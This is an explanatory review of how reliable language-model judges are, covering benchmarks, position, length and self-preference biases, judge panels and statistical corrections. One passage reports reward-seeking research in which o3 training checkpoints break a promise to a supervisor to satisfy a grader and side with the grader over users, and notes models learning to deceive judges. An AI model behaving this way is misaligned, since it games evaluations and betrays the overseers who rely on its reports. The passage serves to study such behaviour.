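Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test judges without relying on human preferences, because people may favour an answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known answers several times each, kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both, a judge gets little help from differences in style. The test has 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

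Tan and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with one that had it write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe the 51% as no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh. A judge that guessed separately for each order would score 25%, although one that guessed once and kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached 81% at its highest reasoning setting.

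By late 2026, scores were much higher. Subramanian found 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning. These scores average over the two answer orders, which is more lenient than requiring the right verdict in both. The stricter rule would probably lower the best judges' scores only slightly, since Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on only 2.2% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped. Cheaper judges scored much lower, with GPT-5.6 without reasoning at 84.4% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 70.1%.

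Between 2023 and 2026, judges became far better at recognising correct answers, but their agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same. A company that checked new judges only against human preferences would have missed most of the improvement.

Much of the difficulty of judging lies in working out the right answer. Tan and colleagues also had the models solve the questions themselves, and overall the models were about as accurate at solving as at judging. The two accuracies were less close within individual subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. In Subramanian's tests, letting a small Qwen model reason before giving its verdict raised its score from 66% to 84%. Giving the decision models a reference answer written by GPT-5.6 brought 11 of the 14 above 90%, though none had reached 85% without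 one.

The wrong answers in JudgeBench are mistakes by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which limits what we can conclude from the high scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45% when Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from its own answers. Companies now need to grade answers from models as capable as the judge, and a judge that catches 95% of GPT-4o's mistakes may do much worse on those models' mistakes.

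### Giving the same verdict twice

Norman and colleagues also ran each comparison several times. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and scores on a scale. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, at 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it also had the worst position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Answers in one position won about 69% of its comparisons, compared with around 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the answers were swapped. A judge can be both consistent and biased because, if it always favors the same position, running it again reproduces the error. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high consistency with strong, though milder, position bias.

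*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same problem in essay scoring. Nine of 12 judges were consistent enough that running them more than once added little. Yet on three of four sets of essays, even the best judge's error was at least as large as the typical difference between two trained human raters. Each judge was too strict or too lenient in its own way, and averaging several of its scores reduces random variation but not this bias.

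Agreement between different judges has a similar weakness. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three people rated AI-written reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges, while chance-corrected agreement among the people was 0.09 to 0.14. The human figures are low partly because almost all the people's ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. But the judges were consistent with each other even though their ratings were not close to the people's, so a second judge can confirm the first one's mistakes.

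Inconsistency matters when two answers are close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority. Roughly a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, but for 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so these figures reflect both chance and position bias.

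### Circular preferences and uncertain scores

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) checked the verdicts of four older models for circular preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. Each model compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the article. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible groups of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one, depending on the judge and the criterion.

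The second range can be high even when cycles are rare, because eight summaries make 56 groups of three. If 1% of groups formed a cycle at random, about 43% of articles would have at least one. When Llama 3.1 70B judged coherence, about as many articles had cycles as scattered random errors would produce. Mistral Small 3.1's cycles were concentrated in fewer articles. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 groups formed a cycle, more than the 14 expected if the judge had picked every winner by coin toss. Removing the cycles did not bring the rankings closer to human rankings overall, so a cycle is mainly useful as a sign that a person should look at that article.

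Gupta and Kumar also used conformal prediction to attach a range to each score. This method starts with a calibration set, a group of items that both people and the judge have scored. Suppose the judge was within one point of the human score on at least 90% of those items. A new summary that the judge scores 3 then gets the range 2 to 4. If the new items resemble the calibration set, such ranges will contain the human score at least about 90% of the time.

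On a five-point scale, the ranges covered about three scores for relevance and almost all five for fluency and consistency. A range of 1 to 5 always contains the human score, so it is uninformative. These judges were therefore close to useless for individual scores on fluency and consistency.

Gupta and Kumar recommend using the width of the range to decide which individual scores to trust, but their evidence for this is weak. The margin is the same for every summary with a given judge and criterion, so the width varies mainly because the ends of the scale cut off some ranges. With a margin of one point, a score of 3 gets three possible values and a score of 5 gets two. Width had a correlation of 0.58 with the judge's actual error across all the data, but between −0.01 and 0.34 within single criteria. The ranges are good for identifying criteria a judge can't handle, but not much use for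 identifying which of its scores are wrong.

### When people disagree

Anyone who disagrees with a label in JudgeBench is wrong, but in most judging tasks disagreement isn't necessarily an error. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. The judge agreed with the most common label less often when fewer people had chosen it.

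Researchers usually combine different people's labels into one, by majority vote or by taking the median, which makes language-model judges look better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority label than with individual people, because combining labels removes some individual quirks. A fair comparison has to measure people against combined labels too.

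He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made this correction for three collections of human ratings in software engineering in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They took out one rater at a time and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others. One task was to rate how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a change to the code. On the half of the notes that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's alpha with the median rating was 0.63, and a single person's alpha with the median of the other raters was 0.57. The difference was too small to be statistically significant. Alpha among the raters was only 0.40, so using that figure for comparison would make GPT-4 seem far better than people.

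A second problem with studying disputed items is that if researchers pick items on which certain people disagree, those people's agreement will necessarily be low, and anyone else will look good by comparison. He et al. showed this by putting a person in the judge's place. On summaries of computer code that two other raters disagreed about, the person appeared to beat those raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested in the same way, appeared to beat them by only 0.26 and 0.30.

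Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below a single person on every criterion, although the difference for code readability was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were no better overall. When they rated whether summaries of Java code covered the right content, their alphas were 0.49 to 0.59, compared with 0.84 for a person. He and colleagues reused the prompts from the original studies, so better prompts might narrow the gap. The physicians' check on HealthBench slightly favoured the models, which suggests that a judge's ability to match a person depends heavily on the task.

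What counts as a correct verdict on a disputed item depends on why people disagree. If two of the shop's staff disagree about whether a customer can return a lamp without its box, they can check the policy to see who is right. If they disagree about whether a reply sounds friendly, they have nothing to check. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that such disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation, which a majority vote erases. If 60% of customers would find a reply friendly, the verdict "friendly" is correct only as a prediction of the majority's opinion, and a judge that answered "60%" would be more informative. The result can also depend on who supplies the labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large differences between groups of annotators on individual items, which a ranking of only a few models can hide.

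Treating every item as having one right answer can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. A rater who would accept either of two verdicts still has to pick one, and the check then penalises a judge that picks the other. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the judge chosen by the usual checks performed 34% worse than the one chosen when the check allowed for several acceptable ratings. The shop could have its staff mark every verdict they would accept for a reply.

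## Systematic errors in judges' verdicts

Averaging over many items reduces a judge's random errors but not its systematic errors, which are called bias. Suppose the shop's judge scores replies out of 10 and is typically off by 2 points at random. The average over 100 replies will be off by about 0.2 points, and the average over 10,000 by about 0.02. But if the judge also gives every long reply an extra point, a model that writes long replies will look a point better than it is, however many replies the shop collects.

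A biased judge can still be consistent. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested judges that grade answers to questions about pictures. It replaced each picture with a black image, which should have lowered the scores sharply. GPT-5.1's scores fell by only 19% of the largest possible drop, which would take a 9 out of 10 to about 7.5. When the question was removed as well, they fell by only 20%. Gemini 3 Pro did far better, with drops of 91% and 99%. Yet GPT-5.1's scores were steady, with a variance of 0.6 between runs compared with 7.3 between items.

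### Position

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice and showed the two answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, picked whichever answer came first on 30%, and picked whichever came second on 5%. Claude v1 was consistent on only 24% and picked the first answer on 75%. This was a hard test, since even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when answers are close in quality. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict, therefore depends on the test as well as the judge.

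Recent flip rates vary widely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) used LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, and found rates of 32% for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for the more accurate MiniMax models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had judges choose between two summaries and found rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek V3.1. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 55% across four older open models and 79% for one of them, Gemma 2.

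Indecision alone can't produce a flip rate above 50%. If a judge ignores the order of two answers and picks a given one with probability p each time, it contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 50%, which it reaches when the judge picks at random with equal odds. Gemma 2's flip rate was higher, so the order must have influenced its verdicts.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini picked the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries and leaned the other way. Among 329 comparisons that the order affected, it picked whichever summary came second both times in 273, and whichever came first both times in 27. So a developer can't look up which way a judge leans and correct for it. The size of the bias also varies between models. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B leaned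 heavily towards one position, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly leaned at all.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) offers weak evidence for its conclusion that position bias is now negligible. It found a position preference of at most 4 points in any of five judges, but it tested them on pairs of identical answers. That test would have missed the bias of the 2023 judges, which also called identical answers a tie but often changed their verdicts when two slightly different answers swapped places.

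The simplest remedy is to randomize the order of the answers. Each verdict is still biased, but the bias helps each model about half the time, so it becomes random error that averaging can remove. This may be enough for ranking models, but it is less satisfactory for labeling individual questions, as when training a router.

The MT-Bench study records a tie when a judge's verdicts conflict after the two answers swap places. This is more careful, but it requires running the judge twice on each pair and discards information. With the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, more than half of all comparisons would become ties, including some in which the judge had a real preference that the order overrode.

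Soumik found that swapping, combined with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, so swapping was probably not the main cause of its improvement. Some of the remaining gain may come from the extra ties, since Soumik counted a tie as correct when people had also judged the answers tied.

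### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward padding, using 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list and insert the new version before the old one, so that an answer with five items had ten but contained no new information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2.

By 2026, some judges preferred shorter answers. Soumik had judges compare 50 answers with versions padded to nearly three times the length, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favoured the padded answers, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly favoured the short ones. All five judges could recognise missing content. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, they chose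 the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Formatting had a larger effect. When the judges compared a plain prose answer with the same content in headings and lists, four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a small sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A company using such a judge to compare two models could easily mistake better formatting for better answers.

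A bias toward long answers can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested scalar reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the right solution 84% of the time when it was long and 50% of the time when it was short. After a correction for length, both figures were about 46%, so the model's high accuracy on long solutions had come from their length. A newer model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, favored short solutions. It picked the right solution 81% of the time when it was short and 56% of the time when it was long, and the correction raised the 56% to 76%.

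For comparisons between chat models, the usual correction for answer length is the length-controlled win rate, which dates from 2024. It uses a regression to predict the judge's choices from the difference in length and other inputs, then estimates how often each model would win if that difference had no effect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that this made rankings harder to manipulate by padding and brought them closer to those from Chatbot Arena votes. It also describes the objection that longer answers may win mainly because they contain more information, in which case the correction can penalise an answer for being thorough.

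### Favouring one's own answers

A judge may vote for its own answers because they are better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 points higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But both also overrated some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers left open whether judges are biased towards their own answers.

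One way to control for quality when testing whether a judge favours its own answers is to look only at questions that the judge answered wrongly and its rival answered correctly. Choosing its own answer is then a mistake, but it may not be favouritism, because a model that couldn't solve a problem will also have trouble recognising the right solution.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of beating the right one. It gave other models' wrong answers almost the same probability, so the result reflected confusion about the questions rather than a preference for its own answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong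 answers 65.4%, which was 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 pairs, the control left only about a tenth of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and all ten then scored the selections out of 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. The largest gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two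 judges that gave almost everything the same score.

The bias returned when selections carried a label saying which model had made them. Judges gave those marked "your own selection" an average of 4.9 and those marked as another model's 4.5, whether or not the label was true. Developers can easily avoid this by hiding who wrote an answer. However, the blind result offers limited reassurance, because Chae and colleagues had models choose from a fixed list, which removed the wording and style through which a judge might favour its own writing.

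Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour models from their own family. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers by other models from the same families. To separate bias from answer quality, they held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others, while Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, a bias of 7.6 points for both. Measuring how much better each judge treated its own family than the others gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's models had written the best answers and Yi's the worst.

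The effect averaged 6.7 points across the four families. This is small compared with the difference between a good model and a bad one, but it matters when models are close. In a 2024 leaderboard of chat models, the typical gap between neighbours in the top ten was about 1 point. Familiarity may explain part of the effect, since judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per word as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%.

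### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for inflated scores that arise when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against each other.

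Their score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Li and colleagues average this excess over the two teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
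|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The score was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, but that doesn't prove those two judges were fair. The score only measures differences between judges, so it would also be zero if both favoured the two students equally.

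The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so telling a judge to be impartial is unlikely to help. Yet a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart identified the right student 82% of the time. Style seems to account for much of the effect. In a later test with GPT and Gemini judges, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

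Companies often train a cheap model on a strong model's answers. If the strong model then judges whether the cheap model's answers are good enough, it will probably rate them too highly, and a router trained on those verdicts will send the cheap model too many requests.

### When the score becomes a target

Biases do more damage when developers use a judge's scores to improve other models, because the optimisation searches for anything that raises the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave too much credit for certain keywords. The optimiser found this weakness without being directed to it, because imitating the wording was an easier way to score well than doing the task precisely.

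A model may also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes.

To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means while its leadership insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. Any difference in the copies' behavior shows whose wishes influence the model more. The documents describe both parties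 because, in preliminary trials with only one, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing.

The experiments used checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needed to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same trend appeared in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints on average sided more with the grader against users, leadership or EU law, but their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

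These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader rather than a language model. Still, the strategy should work with any grader if a model can predict what it rewards. More training may not remove the strategy, because a model that predicts this correctly gets full marks, leaving nothing to penalise. Evaluating the model with a second judge is sensible but may not be enough, because in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues described earlier, models trained by reasoning judges learned to deceive other judges as well.

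### Reference answers and retrained judges

A reference answer gives the judge a basis for grading other than order, length and style. It greatly reduced GPT-4's failures on mathematics, as we saw, but the judge still has to use it properly. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check answers to factual questions against references, and its kappa with human graders was only 0.627. They suspected that it was using its own knowledge instead of comparing the two texts. Telling it not to overthink raised kappa to 0.725.

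Developers can also train a judge to ignore irrelevant features. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model partly on pairs of answers whose order, length or formatting they had altered. The model's agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. It still reached 75.7% without the training stage aimed at bias, so most of the improvement came from learning to judge better in general.

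### Panels of judges

If judges have different biases, combining their verdicts should cancel some of those biases. Verga and colleagues made the best-known case for this with a panel of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with human graders, measured by kappa, on three sets of factual questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
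|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Haiku alone | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three and cost less than a seventh as much. It also graded the models more evenly. On one set of harder questions, the gap between its scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the graded models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. But the panel was barely better than Haiku, its best member. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline on Natural Questions, where the instruction not to overthink would have closed most of its gap with the panel.

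Panels work well only if their members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

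k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

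The July audit by Yang and colleagues also found that panels add little. Error correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by the Qwen judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax ones. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, where accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, are weaker evidence. Even with fully independent errors, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because it was right less than half the time on a two-way choice.

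These results are compatible with those of Verga and colleagues, who compared their panel mainly with GPT-4, whereas Kohli compared his with its best member. He could identify that member only because he had human labels. A company without labels doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel protects it from choosing a bad one. A panel can also dilute favouritism if no model family has more than its share of votes. Once the company has labels for its own task, it will usually do better to use only the best judge and spend the savings on something else.

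### Replacing a judge with a newer one

Switching to a larger or newer judge is no safer a remedy. The July audit compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and gave a smaller but reliable gain on Chatbot Arena votes. No other step between neighbouring models gave a statistically reliable improvement. On PandaLM, a broad set of human comparisons, the largest Qwen scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the pairwise tests, and no judge was best on every dataset.

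The audit covers only two model families, and its datasets are too small to rule out modest gains. JudgeBench scores show that judges have improved over longer periods. But a new judge can have different biases from the old one, so a model's score may change even if its answers haven't. If the shop switches judges, it should have the new one regrade a sample of old replies before comparing this month's scores with last month's.

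## From verdicts to a trustworthy score

When the shop's staff and its judge graded the same 100 replies, each passed 80. The judge failed five good replies and passed five bad ones, so its total was right only because the mistakes cancelled out. If the shop improved its model until 92% of replies were good, a judge with the same error rates would pass about 88%. If the model got worse and only 60% were good, the judge would pass about 66%.

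### From the true share to the approved share

Two rates determine how far the judge's total is off. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a share θ of a model's answers is correct, the judge rightly passes q₁θ of all the answers and wrongly passes (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Writing p for the share it passes, we get the expected value

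E[p] = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

This is a straight line in θ. Its slope, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that is as likely to pass a wrong answer as a right one has a J of 0.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The line is then E[p] = 0.6θ + 0.3, which gives these scores:

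| Share of answers that are correct | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge's scores are too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above it. The judge also shrinks every difference to 0.6 of its true size, so a gap of 10 points between two models looks like 6. In the earlier routing example with 100 questions, each of the strong model's 12 additional correct answers cost 75 units. With this judge, the company would measure a gain of about 7 answers and think each one cost 125 units.

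Solving the equation for θ turns a raw score back into an accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It turns a raw score of 78% into (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.8, the correct value. With real data the result can be impossible. If this judge happened to pass only 28% of a batch, the corrected accuracy would be negative, and Lee and colleagues would round it up to zero.

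### What the correction costs

The shop doesn't know its judge's sensitivity and specificity. It has to estimate them from a calibration set of replies that the staff have graded too, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected score. With n replies graded only by the judge, and a calibration set of m₁ correct and m₀ wrong replies, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

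[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 1,000 replies. Treated as an ordinary percentage, that has a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points either way. If the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, the corrected score of 80% would have a margin of 4.3 points, because the correction divides the sampling error by 0.6 too. If the shop instead estimates the error rates from 200 randomly drawn replies, of which 160 are correct and 40 wrong, the margin grows to 8.9 points. Having the judge grade a million more replies would only reduce it to 7.8, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

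Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging figure of about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. That figure is for a judge that passes only 30% of answers, which corresponds to a corrected accuracy of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. At an accuracy of 80%, their variance formula gives about 560 labels for the same width, split evenly between correct and wrong answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers.

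If the staff graded 200 random replies and ignored the judge, their pass rate would have a margin of 5.5 points, so using the judge has made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the human labels alone. At 90%, it is more precise only for models whose accuracy lies between 17% and 83%. With rates of 90% and 70%, it never is. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

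### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates, and throws away what they show directly about the model. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, a method from 2023, keeps that information. It takes the judge's average on the replies that nobody else has graded, and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the replies that both have graded:

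PPI estimate = judge's average on unlabelled replies + average of (human − judge) on labelled replies.

Suppose the staff pass 164 of 200 random replies (82%), the judge passes 162 of them (81%), and the judge passes 78% of the other 1,000. The judge was 1 point too strict on the 200, so the estimate is 78 + 1 = 79%. Nobody needs to know why the judge errs or in which direction to use this method.

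A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to trust the judge. Its estimate is

human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled replies − judge's average on labelled replies).

A weight λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and is about 0.47 in our example. The judge scored the labelled replies 3 points higher than the rest, which suggests that the staff happened to draw a slightly better batch than average. PPI++ therefore lowers the staff's figure of 82% by 0.47 × 3 points, to 80.6%.

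Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, no method of this general type can beat PPI++ with the best weight. Their formulas give the following margins for our example, in which the true accuracy is 80% and the shop has 200 human labels and 1,000 other replies:

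| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 points |
| PPI | ±5.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 points |

Ordinary PPI does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because it gives the judge's noisy verdicts full weight. With a well-chosen weight, using the judge helps slightly.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and revealed the human vote for a random 10% of comparisons. In three of the six judge–rival pairings, intervals around the judge's raw win rate never contained the true win rate. The 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals usually did, but they were nearly useless because their average width was 76 to 96 points on a 100-point scale. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The usual formula would give an interval of about 23 to 26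 points from the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone, so the judges seem to have added no precision. Both were weak judges, with a J of only 0.14 in half the pairings.

### When the labels are old

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen even though PPI++ is much more precise. Human labels are expensive, they argue, so companies tend to collect them once and keep using them while the model changes.

Suppose the shop collected its labels a year ago, when 50% of replies were correct and our judge passed 60% of all replies. PPI therefore subtracts 10 points from the judge's pass rate. Today 80% of replies are correct and the judge passes 78%, so PPI reports 68%. Rogan–Gladen corrects the pass rate using only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so it still gives 80% if those haven't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the current accuracy at 50% and varied the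 accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled replies are a random sample of the ones to be scored, and they leave such shifts to future work. The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. A team that labels a fresh random sample every month should use PPI++, but one that must rely on old labels can't use it safely and has to assume that its judge's error rates have stayed the same.

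That hope is less secure than it looks in the simulation. Because of the biases described earlier, a judge's error rates can depend on the length and style of the answers, and a new model may write differently from the old one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that can also allow for a judge that performs better on some kinds of output than on others. But each additional group splits the same human labels into smaller samples.

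### One calibration set for two models

A company is most tempted to reuse labels when it compares models. The staff have already graded 200 of the cheap model's replies, so correcting the strong model's score with the same error rates would be convenient. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of reusing error rates in this way.

The test used questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, so the correct answers were known. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final choice removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

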